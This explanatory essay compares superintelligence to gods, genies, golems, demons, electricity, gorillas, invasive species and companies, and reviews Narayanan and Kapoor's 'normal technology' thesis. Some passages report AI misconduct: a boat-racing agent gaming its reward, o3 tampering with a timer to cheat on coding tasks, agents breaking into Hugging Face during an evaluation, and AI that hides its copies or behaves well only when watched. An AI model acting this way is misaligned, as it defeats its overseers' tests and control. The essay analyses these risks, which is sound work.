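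Also in 2023, Altman told the *Financial Times* that OpenAI sells "magic intelligence in the sky", and that ChatGPT and its other products were only channels for it. *Artificial General Intelligence as an Idol for Destruction*, an essay on the website of William Dembski, a philosopher known for defending intelligent design, quotes the phrase as evidence of idolatry and adds that Altman foresees an "omnipotent superintelligence", though the phrase itself does not claim omnipotence. The essay also cites reports that Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, led staff in chants of "Feel the AGI!" and burned effigies. According to *The Atlantic*, which reported the burning, the effigy stood for an AI with the wrong goals, which makes the ceremony more like driving out a demon than worshipping a god.

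The essay defines an idol as a lesser thing that people revere at the expense of a greater one. An idol's power comes from people's faith that they can attain it, whether or not they can. The charge of idolatry therefore doesn't depend on what AI can do, and the essay needs a separate argument that machines will never match the human mind.

The Catholic Church makes a similar criticism without denying that AI is powerful. *Antiqua et nova*, a note that two Vatican departments published in January 2025, calls it idolatry to put something people have made in the place of God. It recalls the psalm about idols that have mouths but cannot speak, and warns that AI may be more seductive than those idols because it can at least seem to speak. It adds that people who worshipped AI would really be worshipping humanity and would become slaves to their own work.

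Pope Leo XIV describes the danger of AI in social terms. His first encyclical, *Magnifica Humanitas*, was published on 25 May 2026, ten days after he signed it (Axios, *5 ways Pope Leo says AI could warp humanity*, 2026). It uses two biblical images: the Tower of Babel, which people built without regard for God or one another, and Nehemiah, who rebuilt the walls of Jerusalem (Deseret News, 2026). The encyclical treats money, rather than the machine, as the idol. It warns against "the idolatry of profit that sacrifices the weak" and against the pretence that data can capture everything about a person (Today's Catholic, 2026). Christopher Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic, attended the presentation (USCCB, *In first encyclical, Pope Leo urges world to 'disarm' AI*, 2026). In August the pope said AI could be a tool of "economic colonialism" (Gioino, *Pope Leo XIV on AI’s new ‘form of domination’*,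 2026).

Robert Wright, who has written books on evolution and religion, uses the comparison differently in *The God Test* (2026), where the test is of humanity. He has long argued that history pushes people towards cooperation in ever larger groups, and he treats AI as a challenge that nations can meet only together. He does not use religious language to describe the machine's powers, so the limits on superintelligence are no objection to that language.

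### Whether belief in superintelligence is a religion

Other writers use the likeness to religion to discredit the idea of superintelligence. In a 2016 talk, *Superintelligence: The Idea That Eats Smart People*, the programmer Maciej Cegłowski said that believers imagine building something with all the attributes of God, which lets committed atheists enjoy the comforts of faith. In his account, they think the machine will be benevolent if the programmers do their work well and the Devil if they make a mistake.

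In *Apocalyptic AI* (2008), Robert Geraci, a scholar of religion, compared the roboticist Hans Moravec and the inventor Ray Kurzweil with ancient Jewish and Christian apocalyptic writers. He argued that both groups feel out of place in the present world, expect a new one soon, and hope to enter it in better bodies. The Social Science Research Council points out that both also believe a time of upheaval must come before the paradise.

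In 2017 Hoel, the neuroscientist who argued that improving one kind of thinking makes a mind worse at something else, called the two sides "deistic" and "evolutionary". On the deistic view, intelligence is a single scale that runs from rocks through mice and Einstein to something nearly omniscient. On the evolutionary view, every mind is adapted to certain problems, just as every organism is adapted to certain places. Hoel asks the reader to imagine an animal that tolerates heat better than the bacteria around deep-sea vents, is hardier than a tardigrade and hunts better than a pack of orcas. He thinks a superintelligence, like this animal, is easy to define but impossible to build.

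Hoel's conclusion, like Kelly's, is too strong, because a dangerous machine would only have to beat people at the skills they use to run the world. Hoel does say that calling a view deistic does not make it wrong, and some of the other debunkers are less careful about this.

A likeness to religion can explain why people believe something, which matters when their belief is the evidence. Suppose someone has no view about superintelligence and learns that many clever people are afraid of it. How much this should change her view depends on how much likelier their fear is if the danger is real than if it is not. To use invented percentages, if clever people would be afraid 60% of the time when the danger is real and 10% of the time when it is not, their fear multiplies the odds of danger by six. If a desire for an apocalypse would make them afraid 50% of the time even when the danger is not real,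 their fear multiplies the odds by only 1.2. A successful debunking can bring the factor down to about one, which returns her to her original estimate but not below it. It has no effect on arguments that she can check for herself.

Religious language has accompanied both failed and successful predictions. The followers of the preacher William Miller expected Christ to return on 22 October 1844, based on Miller's calculations from the Book of Daniel, but he did not. Those who tested the first atomic bomb in 1945 also used religious language. The test was code-named Trinity, and General Thomas Farrell wrote afterwards that it felt blasphemous to tamper with forces reserved to the Almighty. But the physicists had measured how uranium and plutonium nuclei split, and the bomb worked. The evidence behind each prediction would have been a far better guide than the religious language around it.

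People on every side of the dispute about AI also use religious language, so it is a poor way to choose between the sides. Religion News Service's *Building God, Fearing Doom* finds it among accelerationists, who want AI to advance as fast as possible, and among people who expect catastrophe. In *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins*, the journalist John Horgan asked Yudkowsky whether he was religious, and he said no. That does not settle the matter either, because Cegłowski's claim was about atheists.

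Cegłowski knew that describing a belief from the outside does not refute it, and he also offered direct objections. One was that Stephen Hawking, despite his brilliance, could not have got an unwilling cat into a carrier. This objection is about whether ability turns into power, and it does not depend on the comparison with religion. One reply is that Hawking could have paid someone to catch the cat. *Doomer-Described Artificial SuperIntelligence is an Anti-Science Pseudo-Religion* similarly combines a label with a fair complaint, that people use "superintelligence" too loosely for anyone to tell exactly what they mean.

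### Whether Yudkowsky and Soares describe a god

Critics of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* often say that the AI it describes is all-knowing and all-powerful. The magazine *Reason* says that Yudkowsky and Soares assume greater intelligence leads to "omnipotent control".

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* does not support the comparison with a god. It defines a superintelligence as much more capable than any human at almost every sort of prediction and steering, but only on problems where there is room to do substantially better than people. It says that a machine improving itself would eventually run into physical limits, but adds that a supernova is not infinitely hot either and is still hot enough to vaporise nearby planets. In the book's central story, an AI called Sable tries several approaches at once because some of them will fail, whereas an omniscient being would know which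 one to use.

In the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, *Resources for Chapter 6* lists, among the objections the book answers, the point that even a superintelligence can't break the laws of physics. *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, also in the supplement, gives the short answer "Very smart" and sets the limit at what physics permits. It also argues that a strong lead on one or two dimensions might be enough, as small advantages in technology and planning were for the Spanish conquistadors.

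The critics have a stronger case against the two writers' confidence that a machine would get near that ceiling. The chapter that ends the Sable story describes star-sized minds, and oceans that boil as the machines use them for cooling. In If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies' *Why did you write the ending in the way that you did?*, the writers call the particular technologies speculative, but say it is easier to predict that a superintelligence's technology would end up close to the physical limits. If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies' *Nanotechnology and Protein Synthesis* bases such guesses on the machinery of living cells. Cells show what is possible, but not how many years of experiments and construction it would take to get there, and people's chances of stopping the machine depend on how long that takes.

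Yudkowsky and Soares answer that the outcome doesn't depend on how close the machine comes to being a god. If they are right, a machine much less powerful than a god would be enough for their argument, so showing that a machine can't be omnipotent doesn't refute it. Reason's better objection is that the only way to find out what some complex systems will do is to let them run. Like its point about markets, this is a stronger argument against an AI's ability to steer events precisely than against its ability to win.

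### The wish, the maker and the thing called up

Stories about genies and demons are more useful than theology for thinking about how a powerful servant goes wrong, and the stories differ on who is to blame.

In Ovid's version of the myth, King Midas asks the god Bacchus to let everything he touches turn to gold, and then finds that he cannot eat or drink. Bacchus does exactly what Midas asked, so the fault is in the wish. The computer scientist Stuart Russell uses the name "King Midas problem" for what happens when a machine pursues a goal that people gave it, but the goal leaves out something they care about. OpenAI saw a small example in 2016, when it trained a program to play a boat-racing game by rewarding it for points. The program found a lagoon where the boat could circle, hitting the same three targets as they reappeared. The boat caught fire, crashed into other boats and never finished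 the race, but the program scored about 20% more than human players.

Bostrom's 2014 book uses "genie" as a technical term for an AI that carries out a command and then waits for the next one. Yudkowsky wrote in 2007 that there are three kinds of genies: those that are not very powerful or intelligent, those for which no wish is safe, and those to which you can safely say "do what I should wish for". He concluded that careful wording would never be enough, because nobody can list in advance everything they care about.

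Today's language models weaken one part of this comparison, since they usually understand what people mean. A chatbot asked how to get rid of a headache will suggest a painkiller rather than something lethal that would also end the pain. But a model can understand a request and still not do what the user wants. In 2025 METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, found that OpenAI's model o3 sometimes cheated on programming tasks, for example by tampering with the timer that measured how fast its code ran. When METR asked the model whether the user wanted such behaviour, it answered no ten times out of ten. A clearer wish would help if the genie had misunderstood, but this problem requires changing what the model is trying to do.

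Comparing AI to a golem, a clay figure that a rabbi brings to life with a holy word, places responsibility on the maker. In *God & Golem, Inc.* (1964), Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, called the machine the modern counterpart of the golem of Prague. He worried about "gadget worshippers" who hand decisions to machines so that nobody has to answer for the results. In a version of the legend that Jacob Grimm published in 1808, the golem grows a little every day until its maker can no longer reach its forehead to erase the first letter of the word written there. He tells it to pull off his boots and rubs out the letter when it bends down, but the clay collapses and crushes him. The story is an unusually good comparison for switching off a machine because the maker has a method that works but dies because he uses it too late.

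In the legend, the golem's maker knows which letter to erase to stop it, but nobody knows of an equivalent in a language model, whose behaviour comes from billions of numbers that no programmer chose individually.

In the comparison with demons, the danger is the demon itself, whatever people ask of it. At the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in October 2014, Elon Musk said that with AI "we are summoning the demon", and mocked the man in the stories who is sure he can control it with a pentagram and holy water. No wish is safe with a demon and no maker can improve it, so the only remedy is not to summon it. Musk helped found OpenAI in 2015 and started another AI company, xAI, in 2023.

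His comparison of AI to a demon is fair as a warning about overconfidence, but it is misleading about where malice would come from. A demon exists before anyone summons it and hates people by nature, whereas an AI gets its goals from a training process that its developers run and can change. They could still produce a dangerous machine by training it badly. The comparison also suggests that a machine would have to hate people to harm them. Bostrom and Yudkowsky argue that a machine with goals unrelated to people could do as much harm.

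### Experiments on God and trust in AI

In 2020 the psychologists Nicolas Spatola and Karolina Urbanska published two experiments testing whether people connect AI with God. In one, people rated their positive and negative attitudes to several kinds of being. Their attitudes to AI and robots were closer to their attitudes to gods than to humans, whom they grouped with animals. In the other, the researchers flashed a word too briefly for people to notice, then timed how quickly they could tell real words from nonsense. After a word for a god or an artificial being, people recognised religious words faster than neutral ones.

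In eight preregistered experiments with 2,462 participants, Mustafa Karataş and Keisha Cutright (2023) found that thinking about God made people more willing to consider recommendations from an AI, for choices that ranged from food and entertainment to mutual funds and dental procedures. This seems to be because thinking about God made participants feel small, which reminded them that humans make mistakes. Karataş and Cutright also tested whether AI benefits because it seems as mysterious as God, and found no support for that. In data on 53,563 people in 21 countries, religion was also correlated with greater use of automated financial advisers, though this could have many causes.

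Similar findings have a mixed record. In 2007 Azim Shariff and Ara Norenzayan reported that people who had unscrambled sentences containing religious words gave more money to a stranger. Cristina Gomes and Michael McCullough repeated the experiment with a much larger group in 2015 and found no effect. Spatola and Urbanska used a similarly indirect method, flashing words at people, so their second experiment calls for more caution than the work of Karataş and Cutright, who reminded people of God more openly and ran several studies.

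None of these experiments tested the effect of calling an AI a god. The survey of Americans' metaphors found that people who compared AI to a god tended to trust it more, but it could not show whether the comparison or the trust came first. If the comparison does raise trust, Hogarth's warning could have the opposite of its intended effect. Researchers could test this by giving everyone the same AI and describing it to some as god-like and to others as a tool.

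## Comparisons with ordinary technologies and with living things

Many people who build or study AI think it will be more like electricity or the internet than a bomb or a god. Others think a machine that can act by itself has more in common with an animal, a company or a foreign country. The two groups disagree most sharply about whether society can wait for accidents before it makes rules.

### How electricity changed factories

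Economists call a technology general-purpose if most of the economy uses it, it keeps improving, and it prompts people to invent other things. Steam engines, electricity and computers are examples. Such a technology can transform an economy, but usually slowly, because much of the benefit comes from the later inventions.

Thomas Edison opened his first central power station in New York in 1882. Most large factories at the time ran on one big steam engine or water wheel, which turned a long shaft under the ceiling. Belts connected the shaft to each machine. Many of the first owners to buy electric motors replaced the steam engine with one and kept the shafts and belts. According to the technology publisher O'Reilly, early electrification brought little advantage. The large gains came when owners gave each machine its own motor. They could then arrange the machines in the order of the work,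 spread the factory over a single floor, and stop one machine without stopping the rest. These changes required new buildings, routines and training.

The economic historian Paul David found that productivity gains from electrification took about 40 years to appear. Electric motors supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories in 1900 and about half around 1920.

AI can spread faster than electricity did in one respect, because it travels over networks that already exist. But wiring was only part of the delay in electrifying factories. They also had to reorganise their work, as companies that adopt AI do. The analogy is weaker for a superintelligence, because it could design a better factory itself, although people would still have to move the machines.

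### AI as normal technology

The fullest version of this comparison is *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor that the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025. They use "normal" to mean that AI is a tool people can and should control, that controlling it requires no drastic policies or scientific breakthroughs, and that treating AI as a separate species is a mistake. The word does not mean unimportant, since they also count electricity and the internet as normal.

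"AI as Normal Technology" predicts that AI's effects will take decades, because companies have to turn new methods into products, and people and organisations then have to change how they work. In risky work, safety concerns slow this down. The software company Epic sold hospitals a tool to predict sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. The tool did well in the company's own tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, which is too late for an early warning. In less risky work, habits slow adoption. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but for only 0.5% to 3.5% of all working hours.

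Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI's capabilities to keep growing indefinitely, but think people can stop capable systems from gaining dangerous power. People could audit systems before release, monitor them in use, give each one access only to what its task requires, and install automatic shut-offs. They would not have to approve every action or trust the machine completely. Businesses would also try a system on minor decisions before trusting it with major ones. For example, if a robot sent to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible stole them, its owners would shut it down long before they considered letting it run a factory.

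This plan is much easier if AI never far outperforms people who use AI. Narayanan and Kapoor predict that it won't at forecasting political events or at persuading people to act against their own interests. The forecasting prediction may soon fail, since AI systems have been catching up with the best human forecasters. The persuasion prediction is still open. AI has beaten professional fundraisers at raising small donations, but Narayanan and Kapoor had already called such tests weak evidence, because people often give to charity anyway.

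Narayanan and Kapoor favor policies that build resilience, a society's capacity to absorb harm and keep working, over nonproliferation, which tries to keep powerful AI in few hands. Knowledge of how to build AI is widespread and training keeps getting cheaper, so restrictions would have to become ever harsher. Restrictions would also leave many companies dependent on the same few models, with the same weaknesses. Measures that build resilience include early warning systems, protection for whistleblowers and better computer security. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that some of their proposals, such as releasing models openly, could make a superintelligence harder to control, and they recommend pursuing these cautiously and being ready to change course.

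### Replies to Narayanan and Kapoor

Scott Alexander co-wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI automates its own development and soon becomes superintelligent. He replied that there was no reason for evolution to bring human forecasting close to the best possible. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (September 2025), Narayanan and Kapoor answered that they had meant people with tools, whose abilities are not fixed by biology. They added that they had said little about AI that improves itself because they think the main bottlenecks are outside the AI, so improving its design cannot remove them.

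That answer works well for an AI that companies use lawfully, but an AI acting against people's wishes could ignore every bottleneck that is not physical. Narayanan and Kapoor add in a footnote that their whole thesis may be wrong, and that it is more likely to be wrong if AI learns to improve itself.

*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a 2026 essay, grants that they are probably closer to right than wrong about the labour market in 2035, but objects that gradual effects would not show that AI is continuous with earlier technologies. This is a good objection, because something that eventually grows explosively can start slowly.

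The journalist Derek Thompson (2026), in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, also accepted the economic argument but worried about AI gaining dangerous abilities that its developers did not expect. Narayanan and Kapoor replied that month in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*. They acknowledged that slow organisational adoption does not hold attackers back, so their case on misuse depends on whether AI helps defenders more than attackers. They expect schools, hospitals and power grids to be at real risk. But they argue that strengthening defences is more urgent than restricting the release of models, which would gain at most a few months because openly available models are so close behind the best ones.

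Their view of adoption did not change in 2026. In Persuasion's *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn’t All That Revolutionary*, Narayanan still expected the transformation to take decades. The roboticist Rodney Brooks likewise thinks a new technology takes about a human lifetime to reshape the world's economy. In *GenAI as Normal Technology Adoption*, Vinsel (2026) found in November that people were adopting generative AI in a thoroughly ordinary way.

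Kapoor and Narayanan have been more willing to credit AI with progress on capabilities. In May, they and three colleagues used their newsletter, *AI as Normal Technology*, to examine Google's claim that AI agents had built an operating system from a single prompt for about $900. The prompt ran to many thousands of lines, and Google had released neither it nor the code. They still counted the project as further evidence that agents can work alone for very long periods on certain tasks. In essays from later in the year, listed in *At a glance*, they argue that AI won't replace software engineers and can't yet do open-ended AI research. The second claim draws on two case studies in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis et al., 2026). The agents did all the engineering on unpublished research questions, but the original researchers rejected both results.

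In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a cybersecurity evaluation. The incident weakened a different part of Narayanan and Kapoor's thesis, that AI does its harm when people deploy it and not while they are developing it. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (METR, 2026) reported that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack. *Artificial or 'Super Intelligent'?* (Sinha, 2026) lists the incident among the triggers of a new wave of alarm about AI, and argues that talk of rogue synthetic minds misdirects public concern. But the break-in was real whatever people call the agents, and it happened before any customer was using them for this work. It also strengthens the case for the tighter access limits and monitoring that Narayanan and Kapoor recommend.

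### Fire, the internet and social media

In 2018 Sundar Pichai, the head of Google, called AI more profound than electricity or fire. The physicist Max Tegmark uses fire to explain learning from mistakes, since people started many accidental fires before they invented the fire extinguisher. After a 1911 fire at the Triangle shirt factory in New York killed 146 workers, the state passed dozens of new safety laws. An escaped AI might spread by itself, as fire does, but fire cannot plan a way around a firebreak.

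The internet's history suggests that people can make an insecure system safer without closing it. In 1988 Robert Morris, a student, released a worm, a program that copied itself onto thousands of computers, perhaps a tenth of the internet. People responded to such worms by repairing software faster, improving operating systems and paying researchers to report flaws, and not, as Narayanan and Kapoor point out, by restricting access to computers. But unlike the Morris worm, which could only follow its instructions, an AI could change its methods as defenders responded.

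Social media shows how regulation can come too late even when nothing dramatic goes wrong. Narayanan and Kapoor treat it as a case where regulation went badly. Researchers still disagree about how much harm recommendation algorithms do, whereas investigators can usually find the faulty part after a car crash. Competition from TikTok also pushed other companies to rely more on those algorithms. Facebook opened to the general public in 2006, but the first national ban on social media accounts for children under 16, in Australia, took effect only in December 2025. The comparison fits slow, diffuse harms from AI better than it fits an AI that resists correction, because a government can at least give orders to a social media company.

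### Gorillas and aliens

In *Human Compatible* (2019), Stuart Russell describes the "gorilla problem". Gorillas and humans share ancestors, and the survival of gorillas now depends on what humans do. People wanted land, timber and meat, and they had abilities that gorillas could not match, so they endangered gorillas without needing to hate them. Russell asks whether people can keep control of their future once they share the world with machines much more intelligent than themselves.

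The biggest difference from the gorillas' situation is that people design and train the AI. Gorillas did not choose what humans would want, test early humans or decide whether to create more of them. This gives people an advantage, but only as far as training works, and developers cannot yet reliably give an AI the goals they intend. Russell's own proposal relies on the same advantage, since he wants developers to build machines that are uncertain what people want and therefore have a reason to ask and to accept being switched off.

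The history of gorillas also shows that intelligence can take a long time to produce power. Modern humans have existed for about 300,000 years, but they became a threat to gorillas as a whole only recently, with guns, roads and large-scale logging. A superintelligence might gain power much faster, because it would start with access to human science and industry. A weaker species can still do well, but only if the stronger one wants it to. Mountain gorillas, for example, have increased from a few hundred in the 1980s to more than 1,000 because people decided to protect them.

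In 2014 Russell, Tegmark, Stephen Hawking and the physicist Frank Wilczek compared superintelligence to aliens who announce that they will arrive in a few decades. They thought people would prepare for the aliens but were doing little to prepare for AI. The argument depends on advance warning of a powerful arrival, and it supports preparing even if nobody knows what the visitors want. Its main weakness is that aliens would arrive with their technology complete, whereas people build AI in stages, train it on human writing and can study each version. People can also postpone AI, but they could not postpone aliens who were already on their way.

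### Invasive species

In 1935 Australian scientists brought about 100 cane toads from Hawaii to eat the beetles that were damaging sugar cane. The toads did little to control the beetles, but they bred and spread, and there are now probably more than 200 million. People compare an escaped AI to an invasive species because both could multiply and do great damage without being hostile.

The comparison shows why early detection matters so much. Suppose a population doubles every year and people can remove at most 10,000 animals a year. Removal shrinks the population only if it starts with fewer than 10,000 animals. If the population starts at 100, people have

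log₂(10,000/100) ≈ 6.6 years

to begin. If an AI started with 100 copies, doubled their number every day, and defenders could delete 10,000 a day, they would have 6.6 days. These rates are invented, but they show how quickly an opportunity can close. In 1999 biologists found an invasive mussel in marinas in Darwin, Australia, within months of its arrival. The authorities sealed the marinas, poisoned the water and eradicated the mussel in about a month.

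The comparison with toads is weakest on habitat. Toads can live almost anywhere warm and damp, whereas an AI needs computers that people could disconnect. A large AI would have fewer places to hide than a small one. Unlike toads, however, an AI might try to conceal how many copies of itself exist.

### Companies, states and the country of geniuses

Societies use courts, audits and elections to control companies and states, which also have powers and aims of their own. Some people find this comparison reassuring, but the record is mixed. In the early 1800s Britain's East India Company had an army of about 200,000 men and ruled much of India. Parliament had begun to supervise the company in 1773, after a famine in Bengal and the company's near-bankruptcy, but did not take over its government of India until 1858, after a major rebellion. British institutions survived this long delay, during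 which many Indians died.

The main weakness of this comparison is that companies consist of people, who work at human speed and can refuse an order. An organisation made of AIs might lack both restraints. The Foundation for American Innovation's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* (2026) predicts that the effective workforces of leading AI laboratories will grow from thousands to hundreds of thousands within a year or two, and that the vast majority of these workers will be AIs, which do not eat or sleep.

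Amodei first used the phrase "country of geniuses in a datacenter" mainly to describe the benefits of AI, but in *The Adolescence of Technology* he also used it as a warning. He imagines 50 million people, all more capable than any Nobel Prize winner, suddenly appearing somewhere in the world, and asks what a national security adviser should say about them. The comparison works because it combines great ability with speed and large numbers, which people miss when they picture superintelligence as one clever person in a room.

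A real country has territory, factories and usually an army. Amodei's "country of geniuses" would begin in a company's buildings and run on electricity that others supply, so people could in principle shut it down far more easily than they could defeat a nation. The comparison can also obscure a danger, because fifty million copies of one model might share the same goals and flaws, whereas real citizens disagree with one another and some would warn outsiders about a plan to attack.

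### Waiting for the first accident

Societies have often made rules for a technology only after something went wrong. In 1889 an electric current killed a lineman, John Feeks, above a crowded Manhattan street, and the city then cut down many dangerous overhead wires. Insurers, engineers and others agreed on a national electrical code in 1897. After American share prices plunged and mostly recovered within an hour in the Flash Crash of 2010, regulators introduced new automatic trading halts. Narayanan and Kapoor write that food, steamboat and mining companies also neglected safety as they competed, until regulation made them bear the costs.

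But governments regulate some ordinary technologies before they cause harm. Lawfare notes that American regulators approve a new aeroplane before it flies. Narayanan and Kapoor also favour preparing before harm occurs, because resilience requires it, but they object to restricting companies because of harms that nobody has yet demonstrated. *Radical Optionality* replies that delay is tempting under uncertainty but has risks of its own.

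Suppose a society needs n serious accidents before it has good rules, and each has a probability q of being impossible to recover from. The chance of getting as far as the good rules is

(1 − q)ⁿ

If n is 10 and q is one in a million, waiting is almost perfectly safe in this respect, although the accidents may still kill many people. If q is 1%, the chance is about 90%. If q is 20%, it is only 11%. Each comparison implies a different answer mainly because it assumes something different about the first failure:

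| Comparison | Can society wait and then regulate? | Assumption about the first serious failure |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity | Yes, though people die first | The damage stays local, the cause is clear and repairs prevent a repeat |
| Social media | Only at a high cost | Society survives, but cannot easily prove the cause before habits and business interests become entrenched |
| Invasive species | Only if it acts very early | The failure keeps growing by itself and soon outpaces any response |
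| A second, more capable species | No | The failure removes people's ability to correct it |

The table cannot show which assumption is right for superintelligence. AI is likely to fail in smaller ways first, as it did at Hugging Face, and people can learn from those failures, but the lessons may not apply to a much more capable system. A machine that behaved well because it knew people were watching could pass every test designed after earlier accidents. Narayanan and Kapoor consider such deception an engineering problem, because developers can examine a system's internal workings and use other AIs to help detect it. People who prefer the comparison with a second species expect a superintelligence to defeat those checks.
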